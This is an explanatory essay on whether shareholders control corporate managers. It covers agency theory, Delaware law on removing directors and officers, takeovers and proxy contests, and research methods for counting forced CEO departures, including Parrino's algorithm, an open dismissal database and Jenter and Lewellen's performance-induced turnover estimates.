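# CEO turnover, takeovers and activism as evidence of effective owner control

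## Removal as a test of who controls a company

In a large public company, the shareholders own the business and salaried managers run it. There may be hundreds of thousands of shareholders, most with too little stock to have any say in what the chief executive officer (CEO) does. Economists and legal scholars have argued for about a century over whether these owners can still remove a manager who serves them badly, or make that manager change course. Much of the evidence consists of events that researchers can count, such as CEO dismissals, hostile takeovers, activist investors' campaigns and votes against the board's wishes.

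In a principal-agent relationship, an agent does work on behalf of a principal. Eisenhardt's *Agency Theory* calls this relationship "ubiquitous". A CEO is an agent in this sense, and so is AI software that carries out tasks for its user.

Delegation does harm where the two parties want different things, and Berle and Means (1932), in *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control*, used simple arithmetic to explain why they often would. Suppose the people in control of a company own 60% of its stock and make a $1 million profit by selling it overpriced property. As shareholders they bear $600,000 of the company's loss, so they come out $400,000 ahead at the other shareholders' expense. With a 1% stake they would bear only $10,000 and come out $990,000 ahead. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, later linked this conflict to what they named agency costs, which are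 the owners' losses from it plus whatever both sides spend to limit those losses.

### Owners without control

Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, argued that economists needed three concepts instead of two. Ownership is having an interest in an enterprise, management is acting for it, and control is holding the major powers over it. He wrote that, for practical purposes, control lies with whoever has "the actual power to select the board of directors". That power may come from a legal majority of the votes, but he thought that in the typical large corporation it came from a strategic position with no legal basis. His extreme case was the Pennsylvania Railroad, where at the end of 1929 the largest shareholder held 0.34% of the stock and the twenty largest together held 2.7%, so nobody had a block big enough to build a majority around.

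Companies accept this arrangement because selling small stakes to many people raises large sums, spreads the risk and leaves specialists to run the business (Karpoff and Wittry, 2022, *Corporate Takeover Defenses*). The drawback is that managers make the daily decisions while shareholders bear the financial consequences.

The railroad was less typical of its time than Berle and Means made it seem in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They classed only 88 of the 200 largest non-financial companies as under management control, and Cheffins, in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*, notes that they had direct evidence for only 21 of the 88. Dispersed ownership became the norm in the decades after the Second World War. Since then, institutions such as mutual funds have acquired much of the stock, making ownership more concentrated again. Cheffins doubts that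 this has put owners back in control. Institutions could in theory act together against a company's managers, but they are still passive by default, and index funds, which hold the shares in a stock index and compete on low cost, have little reason to be more active.

The institutions also add another agent between savers and the company's board. Strine (2016), in *Can We Do Better by Ordinary Investors?*, describes a "separation of ownership from ownership", because the direct stockholder is now typically a money manager who invests for somebody else. The fund is the agent of a household saving for retirement and a principal of the company's board.

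### From shareholder to board to chief executive

A hundred thousand shareholders cannot run a company by vote, so the law gives the job to a board of directors they elect. The most important American version of that law is Delaware's, because the state has been the favoured legal home of the country's corporations since at least 1930. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* places the company's affairs under the direction of the board. It allows the holders of a majority of the shares to remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause, and leaves the choice of officers, including the CEO, to the bylaws or the board. Most directors serve part time. *The Myth of the Shareholder Franchise* (Bebchuk, 2007) describes their main tasks as hiring the CEO, setting the CEO's pay, monitoring the results and finding a replacement if the results are bad.

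Shareholders therefore cannot ordinarily fire a CEO themselves, and Delaware courts have stopped those who tried. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a case in which shareholders signed a document removing the chief executive. The court found it ineffective because only the board had the power to hire and fire officers. In another case, *Gorman v. Salamone*, which the law firm Hodgson Russ covers, the court held that shareholders could not remove an officer directly unless the company's charter authorised them to interfere in its management. Owners who want a new CEO must persuade the directors or replace them.

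Judges decline to second-guess business decisions partly because they assume that dissatisfied shareholders can vote the board out, as Bebchuk shows from their opinions. But shareholders can have the legal right to remove directors without having effective control, which is the ability to remove or redirect an agent in practice. For example, the statute allows a company to divide its directors into three classes and put only one class up for election each year. Shareholders may then remove a director mid-term only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise, so a challenger who wants a majority of the board has to win two elections at least a year apart.

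A small shareholder's own vote has almost no effect, so in practice, Means observed, the shareholder either doesn't vote or signs a proxy, a form that transfers the vote to someone else. The existing management chooses who receives these proxies, so where there is no large shareholder, managers can "virtually dictate their own successors".

### Five routes to a manager

Owners can remove a manager in several ways, each of which depends on a different party being willing to act and bear the cost.

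| Route | Who must act | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal by the board | A majority of the directors | The company, and through it all shareholders |
| Takeover | A bidder, and enough shareholders willing to sell | The bidder; the target pays for its own defence |
| Proxy contest | A dissident shareholder, and enough others to outvote the board's candidates | The dissident, unless it wins; the company pays for the incumbents |
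| Private pressure | An investor whom the board has reason to heed | The investor |
| Dissenting vote | A large number of shareholders | Each voter, a very small amount |

In a takeover, the bidder buys the company and can then install its own managers. A takeover is hostile if the target's management resists it. Over 99% of mature American firms have at least one of six common takeover defences, according to Karpoff and Wittry, though the six include large severance deals for executives, which most evidence suggests make acquisitions easier. The poison pill is a stronger obstacle. Once a hostile buyer's stake passes a threshold, the pill lets all other shareholders buy discounted shares, which makes it ruinously expensive for the buyer to increase its stake further. The directors can cancel the pill, so a bidder can get past it by replacing them. When AlliedSignal bid for AMP in 1998, it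 asked AMP's shareholders to elect a board that would accept the offer.

A proxy contest is an election of this kind, in which a dissident shareholder asks the others to vote for its own candidates. Whether anyone starts one depends largely on who pays for it. Bebchuk gives the example of a shareholder who owns 3% of a company worth $200 million and could mount a contest for $0.5 million, with an even chance of winning. In the example, a win would raise the company's value by 5%, and a loss would still raise it by 2% because the challenge would push the incumbents to improve. The incumbents would spend 1% of the company's value defending themselves. The average net gain is therefore 2.5%, or $5 million, which is ten times the challenger's outlay, but the challenger's share is only $150,000. Since the company reimburses a challenger only after a win, the challenger's expected cost is half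 of $0.5 million, or $250,000. The challenger would therefore expect to lose $100,000 on a contest that would benefit the shareholders as a group.

Bebchuk also counted such contests and found 303 cases in 1996–2005 in which someone sought proxies against management. Many concerned a merger vote or the sale of the company, and only 118 involved a rival team that wanted to run the business differently. Twenty-four of the 118 targets were worth more than $200 million, and the challengers won at eight of those. He concluded that the shareholders' power to replace directors was a myth. Lipton and Savitt (2007) replied in *The Many Myths of Lucian Bebchuk* that he had conceded in an earlier draft that he had no direct evidence of how his proposed reforms would affect company value. That is a fair objection to the reforms, but it does not affect his count, which covers only the decade to 2005.

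Private pressure is harder to count, because it leaves a public trace mainly when it fails. In the late 1920s John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of the Standard Oil Company of Indiana, asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused, and he had the board's support and the use of the company's proxy machinery. Rockefeller then paid for a campaign among the other shareholders and won the election of directors in early 1929 with 59% of all the votes outstanding, which ended Stewart's career at the company. Means thought the case marked the borderline between control by a large shareholder and control by management, and wondered whether a man with less money and prestige could have won. If Stewart had resigned when first asked, Rockefeller would have had no less power, but a count of proxy contests would have missed it.

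A dissenting vote, such as one against an executive pay plan or a director running unopposed, is the cheapest of the five to use. It rarely removes anyone by itself. It also has a milder form of the challenger's problem, because a shareholder who studies the question carefully does that work alone but shares the benefit of a better decision with every other shareholder.

### What a removal rate measures

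The most familiar measure is forced turnover, the CEO departures that researchers classify as dismissals. In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen prefer to count departures that would not have happened had performance been good, regardless of who initiated them.

Researchers usually measure the frequency of each event as a hazard rate, the share of CEOs or companies still at risk that experience it in a given year. If bidders take over 10 of 200 companies in one year, the hazard rate is 5%. If they take over 10 more the next year, it is 10 out of the remaining 190, or about 5.3%.

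A hazard rate for dismissals shows how often CEOs lose their jobs, but not whether they lose them for doing badly. For that, a researcher needs the turnover-performance sensitivity, which is how much the chance of a CEO's departure rises as the company's performance falls. The table below shows three hypothetical groups of 200 companies. In each group, 100 performed well last year and 100 performed poorly.

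| Invented group | CEOs dismissed at the 100 good performers | CEOs dismissed at the 100 poor performers | Removal rate | Sensitivity (poor minus good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 5 | 5 | 5% | 0 points |
| Birch | 1 | 9 | 5% | 8 points |
| Cedar | 0 | 4 | 2% | 4 points |

Alder and Birch have the same removal rate, but good results don't make a CEO in Alder any safer, so boards there must be dismissing people for some other reason. Cedar's boards dismiss fewer than half as many CEOs as Alder's, and only at poorly performing companies. When the groups of good and poor performers are equal in size, the removal rate is the average of their dismissal rates and the sensitivity is the difference between them, so either can change while the other stays the same. Dividing the two rates instead of subtracting them would rank Cedar above Birch, because no good performer in Cedar dismissed its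 CEO.

The two figures together still do not show whether owners are in control. In Cedar, 96 of the 100 CEOs with poor results kept their jobs. They may have been entrenched, meaning protected from removal even when shareholders would gain from replacing them. But the table would look the same if most of them were unlucky, or were better than anyone the board could have hired.

### Removing a manager and redirecting one who stays

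Owners often want the present manager to do something differently, such as sell a division or drop an acquisition, rather than leave. A CEO who gives way to them keeps the job and never appears in the turnover figures. Means allowed for this when he defined control, writing that its major elements sometimes take effect through "dictation to the management" rather than the choice of directors, as when a bank sets the policy of a company heavily in debt to it. Karpoff and Wittry likewise cite theory and evidence that the threat of a takeover disciplines managers even without a bid.

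Delaware judges have disagreed about when a shareholder without a majority controls a company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What History Tells Us About Non-Majority Control* (2026) describes two schools of thought. The formal school looked for control over the board and in effect disregarded stakes below 35%. The functional school looked for control over what the company does, and was ready to find it in smaller stakes combined with other sources of influence. Counting removals fits the formal view more closely. It also has a practical advantage, because a departure has a date, whereas recognising that owners have redirected a manager requires knowing what the manager would have done if left alone.

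The test is therefore whether the principal can change what happens when the agent performs badly, which is broader than whether somebody lost a job. A dismissal is evidence that the principal can do so if bad performance led to it and the owners' power helped bring it about. A change of strategy under a CEO who keeps the job can be equally good evidence, on the same conditions. With an AI agent, the counterpart of dismissal is withdrawing its permissions or taking it out of service, and the counterpart of a change of strategy is interrupting it mid-task or overruling what it proposes to do.

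## Which CEO departures count as firings

Companies seldom announce that the board has fired the CEO, so anyone counting dismissals has to judge whether each departure was a firing. Companies do not have to disclose the true reason, as Jenter and Lewellen point out, and both the board and the CEO usually benefit from a gentler account.

*A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) explains why many companies describe a forced exit as voluntary. Doing so lets the CEO keep a retirement and severance package. It also helps the company, because the board wants a calm handover and an open dismissal might invalidate the clause that stops the CEO from working for a competitor. A CEO with a large shareholding or a long tenure can bargain over the terms of the exit, including how the company words it.

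Many researchers have avoided deciding which departures were firings by counting departures of every kind. Gentry and colleagues found 85 empirical papers on CEO succession in two leading management journals, and only 27 measured dismissal directly.

### Parrino's algorithm

One popular way of separating forced from voluntary departures comes from a 1997 paper by the finance scholar Robert Parrino. *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance* (Huson, Malatesta and Parrino, 2002) applied it as follows.

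1. If the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company fired the CEO or forced the CEO out, or that the CEO left over policy differences, the departure is forced.
2. If the *Journal* reported nothing of the kind and the CEO was 60 or older, the departure is voluntary.
3. If the CEO was under 60, the researcher looks at the reason the *Journal* gave. Death, poor health and another job, inside or outside the company, are acceptable reasons. Without one of them, the departure is provisionally forced.
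4. Retirement is an acceptable reason for a CEO under 60 only if the company announced it at least six months ahead. Otherwise the departure is again provisionally forced.
5. The researcher searches the business and trade press for more about each provisional case. It becomes voluntary if the CEO took a comparable job elsewhere, or left for personal or business reasons unrelated to the company's activities.

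Companies can usually announce a CEO's planned retirement well in advance, which is the reason for the notice rule. A 55-year-old CEO who retires without notice probably did not plan to.

The last step can only reclassify forced departures as voluntary. The rules include no matching search for a 62-year-old whose firing the *Journal* missed. This matters because many departing CEOs are past the age cut-off. In Huson and colleagues' sample of 1,344 successions at large American companies between 1971 and 1994, the median departing CEO was 63. More than half of the departures were therefore exempt from the tests of reason and notice, and could count as forced only if the press reported a firing. In all, 16% of the departures counted as forced. Jenter and Lewellen, using the same algorithm on their own sample, found almost no forced departures among CEOs of 60 or more, although "voluntary" exits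 also became more common as performance worsened.

### An open database of departures

Gentry and colleagues wanted a classification that other researchers could check and correct. They covered the Standard and Poor's 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies, from 2000 to 2018. Execucomp, a commercial database of executives, showed 6,575 possible CEO changes in that period. They discarded 2,434 because no CEO had left. In some cases the company had changed its name, and in others the executive ran only a division. That left 4,141 departures.

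An automated search of Google News produced 28,424 articles, and workers hired online picked out the 5,242 about a CEO's departure. Coders read these articles and the companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and looked for further sources when needed. Undergraduates coded 2,848 events under the supervision of two doctoral students. After the pandemic closed their computer lab, a data collection company coded another 1,287. The students settled unclear cases by discussion and took the hardest to one of the four authors.

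| Category | What coders looked for | Departures |
|---|---|---|
| Death | The CEO died in office | 48 |
| Illness | An announcement that the CEO was leaving for health reasons | 69 |
| Dismissal for job performance | Negative coverage, often citing poor results or weak leadership | 870 |
| Dismissal for personal conduct | A breach of company policy, usually with an immediate exit | 153 |
| Retirement | Admiring coverage, often with a comment from the CEO | 2,193 |
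| New opportunity | A move to another company or a new venture | 117 |
| Other | Interim CEOs, mergers, companies that ceased to exist | 649 |
| Missing | Too little information to decide | 42 |

The two kinds of dismissal total 1,023, or 30% of the 3,450 departures outside the last two categories. Dismissals for job performance alone make up 25%. Both figures are well above the 16% that Huson and colleagues found, but the companies and years differ, so boards may also have become more willing to fire CEOs.

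The coders used no age cut-off, since companies set different retirement ages. They assumed a departure was voluntary unless they found enough evidence otherwise, and where accounts had changed over time, they followed the most recent one. Later information often mattered for dismissals over conduct, some of which became recognisable only long after the event. Each entry includes a short narrative and links to its sources, so readers can see why the coders decided as they did. A later version, *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023* (2021), adds earlier and later years and invites corrections.

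To test consistency, an independent coder re-examined 200 of the events using the same instructions and classified 87% of them the same way. Researchers who write their own instructions agree much less.

### Where the datasets disagree

Gentry and colleagues compared their dataset of CEO dismissals with three that other researchers had used in published papers. The correlations between pairs of datasets, where 1 would mean identical coding and 0 no relationship, ranged from 0.43 to 0.62. Their dataset correlated with the other three at 0.47, 0.54 and 0.60. Between 10% and 25% of the departures were coded differently, depending on the pair.

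The overall disagreement rate understates how much the datasets disagree about dismissals, because most departures are not coded as dismissals in any dataset. Suppose two datasets cover the same 100 departures, each codes 25 as dismissals, and they disagree about 20 cases. They then share 15 dismissals, and each has 10 that the other does not. Only 60% of the dismissals in either dataset are also coded as dismissals in the other, and the correlation between the two codings is 0.47.

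Some of the disagreement came from plain mistakes. One dataset listed Thomas Seifert's departure from the chip maker AMD as a CEO dismissal, although he had only been interim CEO and later resigned as finance chief. More of it came from rules of thumb, such as the common assumptions that a dismissed CEO leaves the board and that anyone past 64 is retiring. Both were wrong for Ray Irani at Occidental Petroleum. In 2010, while large institutional investors were demanding change, the board announced that Irani would step down as CEO. He was 75 and stayed on as executive chairman, so one dataset recorded a voluntary exit. Gentry and colleagues consider it a negotiated ouster, and shareholders later denied Irani the votes he needed to remain a director. A count based on that dataset would miss a removal in which owners played an obvious part.

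Gentry and colleagues ran the same statistical model on all four datasets to see whether such differences affect research findings. Poor stock returns were associated with more dismissals in every dataset. A fall from the 75th to the 25th percentile of returns raised the probability of dismissal by 52% in their own data and by 68% in one of the others. Each additional analyst downgrade of the company's stock raised the likelihood of dismissal by 10–11% in two datasets and by 7% in a third, but had no detectable effect in the fourth. Return on assets, an accounting measure of profitability, had no clear effect in any of them.

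The choice of dataset therefore changes the estimated strength of the link with stock returns but not its direction. The exact estimates need some caution, because the paper prints the same coefficients on seven of the eight explanatory variables for two of the older datasets. The samples differ in size, so this looks like a copying error.

Gentry and colleagues also separated dismissals for performance from those for personal conduct. This weakened the links with analysts' downgrades and recommendations. They had expected a stronger link with performance, since a scandal need not have anything to do with results. To explain the finding, they cite Brian Dunn, who left Best Buy in 2012 after the company said he had violated its personal conduct policies. Sales had been falling for months, and the board might have been more patient with a CEO who was doing well.

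Relying on press coverage creates another problem for studying this link. When Donald Peterson stepped down at the telecoms company Avaya in 2006, another dataset recorded a voluntary exit because he stayed on as chairman for two months. Gentry and colleagues argue that the company forced him out, partly because its quarterly profit had fallen from $194 million to $44 million. The fall in profit is reasonable evidence in a single case, but if coders are more likely to classify a departure as a dismissal when profits have fallen, a study of their data will find a link between poor performance and dismissal that their coding partly created. Parrino's rules avoid this problem because they use the CEO's age, the stated reason and the notice period, but not performance.

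### Push-out scores and board minutes

*Data on departure reasons in US CEO turnover over fiscal years 1992-2020* covers 3,100 firms and classifies departures differently, using five categories: resigned, fired, retired, ill or dead, and moved to other duties in the same firm. Because resignations have their own category, coders don't have to guess which ones were forced, but anyone calculating a firing rate must still decide how many were voluntary.

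The research firm exechange scores CEO departures by their circumstances. It gave Laxman Narasimhan's exit from Starbucks in August 2024 a "push-out score" of 9, according to its *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025*. Starbucks had said only that he was stepping down, but he was 57, had been in the job for 17 months and left immediately, and the share price had fallen by more than 20%.

A shorter version for academic use, exechange's *Simplified Push-out Algorithm*, begins with open dismissals and reports of pressure, both of which count as forced. A move to a comparable or better job within three months counts as voluntary, and a move to a lesser one as forced. For departures that are still undecided, the researcher checks seven warning signs:

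- an age under 60
- less than two months' notice
- less than three years in the job
- a poor share price
- an unclear reason for leaving
- recent bad news or a critical situation at the company
- trouble with the succession, such as having no permanent successor ready

A departure counts as forced if it shows four of the seven signs. This method can identify firings that nobody reported, but two of the signs are measures of poor performance or close to it. That makes it badly suited to testing whether boards fire CEOs for poor performance, because poor performance already helps classify a departure as forced.

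All of these methods use public information. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses a better source, the uncensored minutes of board meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover one year at each company between 2007 and 2009. Four of the companies replaced their CEO or were in the process of replacing him or her during that year. In at least two of these cases, the board coerced the CEO into leaving, though the departure could have passed for voluntary.

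One of these CEOs was young and good at launching and financing new projects, but poor at daily operations and employee relations. The operating figures became so bad that the CEO stopped reporting them to the board. After many months the directors agreed that they had the wrong person, and some of them told the CEO so several times. The CEO then found a good executive job at another firm. The public heard only that the CEO had accepted a new position and that the company was grateful for a significant contribution.

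Every method described above would class this departure as voluntary based on the public record. Parrino's rules accept another job as a reason for leaving voluntarily, Gentry and colleagues have a category for new opportunities, and exechange treats a move to a comparable post as a career rise. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach acknowledge that four departures at government-owned companies are far too few to estimate how common hidden firings are. But since two of the four were hidden firings, such cases are unlikely to be rare.

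### Pat Gelsinger's retirement from Intel

On 2 December 2024 Intel (2024) announced that its CEO, Pat Gelsinger, had retired and left the board the day before. The board's chair thanked him for his years of service, and Gelsinger called leading the company "the honor of my lifetime". Two executives became interim co-CEOs while the board looked for a successor. In an SEC filing, Intel (2024) wrote instead that he had "resigned", and disclosed severance terms. Bloomberg Law's *Intel Set to Pay Ousted CEO Gelsinger as Much as $10 Million* (2024) describes a package of salary and bonuses.

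The first press report, Associated Press' *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger announces immediate retirement, company names 2 interim co-CEOs* (2024), was a one-sentence alert that added nothing to the announcement. The same day, Bloomberg's *Intel CEO Forced Out by Board Frustrated With Slow Progress* (2024) cited unnamed sources who said the board had lost confidence in Gelsinger's plans to turn the company around and had given him the choice of retiring or losing his job. Two days later, Fortune (2024) noted that multiple outlets had reported that the board forced him out.

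Under the first step of Parrino's rules, Gelsinger's departure is forced if the *Wall Street Journal* reported pressure from the board. Otherwise it is voluntary, because he was 63, according to Entrepreneur, and so old enough to retire without notice. If he had been 59, Intel's announcement alone would have made it provisionally forced, because the company gave no notice.

Under the database's categories, the classification also depends on the source. Intel's announcement, with its warm tone and its comment from the departing CEO, fits the description of a retirement almost exactly, and coders assume that a departure is voluntary until they find evidence against it. With Bloomberg's report as that evidence, they would classify the case as a dismissal for job performance.

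| Method | Without a report of board pressure | With such a report |
|---|---|---|
| Parrino's algorithm | Voluntary | Forced, if the *Journal* carried the report |
| Gentry and colleagues' categories | Voluntary (retirement) | Forced (job performance) |
| Simplified push-out algorithm | Probably forced | Forced |

The push-out method probably reaches its answer without press reports because four of its seven signs are present. Gelsinger left without notice, Intel had no permanent successor, its share price had fallen since he took over in February 2021, and the company was in the middle of a difficult turnaround. His age and his tenure of almost four years do not suggest a push-out.

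Under the other two methods, the classification depends on whether someone close to the board talked to a reporter. That is fairly likely at a company as prominent as Intel, but a small manufacturer's CEO can leave in the same way without any journalist asking why.

### Which way the errors run

Misclassification can raise a removal rate as well as lower it. If a 52-year-old CEO resigns for family reasons that the press never mentions, the departure counts as forced under Parrino's rules. Missed firings are probably much more common, though, because companies and CEOs often have reasons to present a firing as a retirement and hardly ever the reverse. The age cut-off in Parrino's algorithm and the open database's assumption of a voluntary exit also make missed firings more likely.

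Suppose that 100 of 1,000 CEOs leave in a year and that boards forced out 30 of them. A researcher identifies 18 of the 30 and mistakes four of the 70 voluntary exits for firings. The researcher therefore counts 22 firings, a removal rate of 2.2%, when the true rate is 3%. The two kinds of error would cancel out only if the researcher misread 12 of the voluntary exits, or about one in six.

Studies also tend to count more firings when they use better sources. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach cite a 2004 report that used companies' own press releases and classified 4% of CEO departures at the large companies in the S&P 500 as forced. Studies that used the *Wall Street Journal* found 16% and 17%. The samples differ, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the sources, but it is in the direction we would expect if companies conceal firings.

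The undercount is greater among older CEOs, because the age cut-off hides more of their firings. Older CEOs also tend to have been in office longest, so the measured removal rate would fall with tenure even if boards were equally willing to fire everyone. Researchers could easily mistake that decline for entrenchment. A forced-turnover rate drawn from press reports therefore probably underestimates how often boards remove CEOs, though it is not a strict minimum because some of the departures it includes were voluntary.

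## How strongly poor performance predicts a CEO's exit

Missed firings lower the removal rate and can also hide the link between a CEO's results and the CEO's chances of keeping the job. For decades, researchers found that link surprisingly weak. They typically ranked companies by performance and compared forced turnover in the top and bottom tenths. Jenter and Lewellen list seven studies of the question, published between 1985 and 2001. The annual chance of a forced departure was only 2 to 6 percentage points higher in the bottom tenth than in the top tenth, depending on the sample.

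A gap that small gives a CEO little reason to fear dismissal for poor performance. If dismissal would cost a CEO $5 million, running one of the worst companies instead of one of the best raises the expected annual loss by only $100,000 to $300,000. The economists Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy concluded in 1990 that dismissals were not an important source of incentives for CEOs. Several other researchers interpreted the rarity of firings as a sign that CEOs were entrenched.

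### The best performers as a baseline

Jenter and Lewellen avoided the problem of labelling departures by not labelling them at all. CEOs leave even the most successful companies, usually for reasons such as retirement that have nothing to do with poor results. The departure rate at those companies is therefore an estimate of how many CEOs would leave any company regardless of performance. If the rate is higher at companies that did worse, Jenter and Lewellen attribute the excess to performance. They calculate it as follows:

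Performance-induced turnover = (turnover at a given performance level − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

The division corrects for the overlap between CEOs who would have left anyway and CEOs whom the board would have fired. For example, a 65-year-old CEO with terrible results might retire when the board would otherwise have fired him. Poor performance can add departures only among CEOs who were not already leaving, so the formula expresses the extra departures as a share of that group.

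Their main sample contains 2,727 departures from 2,977 American companies between 1993 and 2011. They measured each company's stock returns against its industry, usually over about three years, and adjusted for company size, the CEO's age and tenure, and other factors. The estimated chance that a CEO would leave within a year was 7.7% in the top decile of performance and 18.7% in the bottom one. Dividing the 11-point difference by the 92.3% who would otherwise have stayed gives a performance-induced turnover rate of 12% in the bottom decile.

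Turnover due to poor performance averaged 4.4% a year across all ten deciles. Total turnover was 11.7%, so this was about 38% of all departures.

This first estimate assumes that performance never causes a departure in the top decile, which is probably too strict, because a company at the 91st percentile may still have disappointed its board. Jenter and Lewellen therefore used a second method, which jointly estimates turnover that is unaffected by performance and turnover that shrinks smoothly towards zero as performance improves. They estimated performance-induced turnover at 2.1% a year for a company at the 95th percentile and 13.3% for one at the 5th. The average was 6.4%, or 55% of all departures.

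They tested both methods on a million simulated CEO-years for which they had set the true rates. The second method recovered those rates almost exactly, and the first slightly underestimated them. This suggests the mathematics is sound, but they built the simulation from the same two kinds of turnover that the second method assumes, so it cannot show that real departures work that way.

### "Voluntary" departures after poor results

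The new estimates are about twice the share of departures that earlier studies classified as forced. To find out why, Jenter and Lewellen also sorted the departures with Parrino's algorithm, which uses press reports, the CEO's age and how much notice was given to separate forced departures from voluntary ones. The annual rate of "voluntary" departures was 6.8% at companies above the 95th percentile of performance and 13.7% at companies below the 5th. If all those CEOs had left for reasons unrelated to performance, the two rates should have been about the same. Adjusting for age and other characteristics narrows the difference but does not remove it, with rates of 7.6% at the 95th percentile and 11.9% at the 5th.

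They also estimated the probability that performance had caused each departure. It was above one half for 82% of the forced departures and 41% of the supposedly voluntary ones.

The labels matter most for CEOs who have been in the job a long time. Researchers had noticed that forced turnover falls steeply with tenure and had put this down to growing entrenchment. Performance-induced turnover falls much less:

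| Years in the job | Forced turnover per year | Performance-induced turnover per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| 7–8 | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| 17 or more | 1.0% | 5.3% |

Forced turnover drops by 78% between the first row and the last, while performance-induced turnover drops by about 25%. Much of the apparent entrenchment therefore comes from the algorithm's age cut-off, though the 25% decline may still reflect some entrenchment. Founders also have fewer forced departures than other CEOs, but Jenter and Lewellen found no sign that they were less likely to leave because of poor performance.

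A good record from long ago offers a CEO little protection. Results from the year before the departure had roughly three times as much influence as results from two years earlier, and older results had very little. This is odd if boards are gradually learning how able a CEO is, because a result from six years ago would then be as informative as last year's. Jenter and Lewellen suggest that a CEO's fit with the company may change quickly, in which case boards are right to concentrate on recent results.

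### What could make the estimate wrong

Several of the method's likely errors would make the true figure higher than 38% or even 55%. If other companies hire away successful CEOs, the baseline is too high and the formula subtracts too much, though Jenter and Lewellen cite evidence that this rarely happens. Boards also know things that the share price does not reflect, so stock returns are an imperfect measure of the performance that boards judge. Finally, investors who expect a bad CEO to be fired may bid up the shares in the hope of a better successor, which makes the company's performance look less poor.

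Other errors would push the estimate up. The method attributes all the extra turnover at poorly performing companies to their performance, but something else may cause both the turnover and the poor performance. A CEO who is ill, for example, may run the company badly and then leave for health reasons. The measured returns also include the year of the departure, so if a CEO resigns unexpectedly and alarmed investors sell, the fall in the share price makes it look as if poor performance came first.

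The method also does not show who decided that the CEO should leave, so a CEO who gives up after three bad years counts the same as one whom the board dismisses. As Jenter and Lewellen point out, this may not matter much for the company's future, since a bad match has ended either way. But it matters for judging owner control, because a CEO who gave up would have left even if the shareholders had been powerless.

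What happens to CEOs after they leave suggests that few of them wanted to go. In *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2015) followed American companies other than financial firms and utilities from 1991 to 2007. They found 6,787 changes of CEO in 60,816 company-years, or 11.16% a year. News reports openly described a departure as forced in only 0.97% of company-years. Among S&P 1500 companies, the openly forced rate was 1.54%, but CEOs left with severance pay or a consulting agreement in 4.81% of company-years. If such payments usually accompany a firing, the press missed most firings.

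Only 5.46% of the departing CEOs under 60 later held a top executive job at another company in the same large database. Among those who did, the median new job paid about three-quarters as much as the old one. Fee and colleagues conclude that most departures are unwelcome and that researchers should treat a departure as involuntary without strong evidence otherwise.

That probably goes too far. The data already excluded CEOs who moved straight to an executive job elsewhere, who are the ones most likely to have left by choice. A rich 58-year-old may also not want another job. But the employment figures make it hard to believe that most CEOs who leave after bad results are pursuing better opportunities.

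### Turnover since the 1970s

The share of departures that researchers label as forced doesn't reliably show long-term change because their methods differ so much. In the studies that Jenter and Lewellen collected, the share was 20% in a 1988 paper, 13% in a 2001 paper by Huson, Parrino and Starks, and 21% in two papers from 2012 and 2013. Fee and colleagues cite Huson, Parrino and Starks for evidence that turnover patterns changed over time. Still, total turnover is easier to compare across decades because researchers don't have to guess why each CEO left.

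Kaplan and Minton (2006), in *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?*, measured CEO turnover in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by sales. They distinguished internal turnover, where the company continues under a new CEO, from external turnover, where the CEO loses the job through a takeover or bankruptcy. The rates in the first three rows below come from earlier studies of a different group of large companies, which covered only internal turnover.

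| Period | Internal turnover per year | Total, with takeovers and bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 10.2% | – |
| 1980s | 10.0% | – |
| 1990s | 11.3% | – |
| 1992–1997 | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| 1998–2005 | 12.8% | 16.5% |

Total CEO turnover averaged 14.9% a year from 1992 to 2005, which implies an average tenure of 6.7 years. Kaplan and Minton reasonably conclude that the job had become more precarious than people realised, but much of the contrast with the older figures comes from including takeovers and bankruptcies. Internal turnover was 11.8%, not far above the 10% to 11% of earlier decades. Total turnover also varied widely by year, from 25.0% in 2000 to 6.4% in 2003.

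Internal turnover became more sensitive to performance, which is the stronger evidence of change. In 1998–2005, a fall of one standard deviation in a company's stock return relative to its industry, about 38 percentage points, raised the chance of a change of CEO by 3.5 percentage points. Kaplan and Minton judged this response stronger than an earlier study had found in any period between 1970 and 1995. External turnover, which comes through takeovers and bankruptcies, had no significant link with stock performance, so it was not reliably removing the CEOs with the worst returns in these years.

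Later figures on dismissals come from the Conference Board, a business research group. *Exit of Older CEOs from U.S. Companies Slows, The Conference Board Reports* (Albany CEO, 2016) puts the lowest dismissal rate between 2001 and 2015 at 13.2%, in 2005. Kaplan and Minton found very high total turnover that year, so high turnover does not necessarily mean that boards are firing many CEOs. *Changes in CEO Succession* (Meyer and Murray, 2019) reports that 30.5% of successions in 2018 were involuntary, the highest share since 2002 and above the average of 24.1%.

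### Whether boards blame CEOs for a bad year in their industry

A CEO's results depend partly on things that no CEO controls. Suppose a jump in fuel prices cuts airlines' share prices by an average of 20%, and one airline's shares fall by 25%. To judge its CEO, that airline's board should consider the extra 5 percentage points and ignore the other 20. Economists call this relative performance evaluation. Studies using data from the 1970s and 1980s found that boards did roughly this when deciding whether to keep a CEO.

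Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, found that CEOs were more likely to be forced out when their industry performed poorly. They collected 1,590 CEO departures from 1993 to 2001 and split each company's performance into a part explained by its industry and a part specific to the company. When the industry part fell from its 75th to its 25th percentile, the probability of a forced departure rose by about 50%, even after they allowed for the company's own performance, so CEOs were apparently losing their jobs because of industry conditions outside their control.

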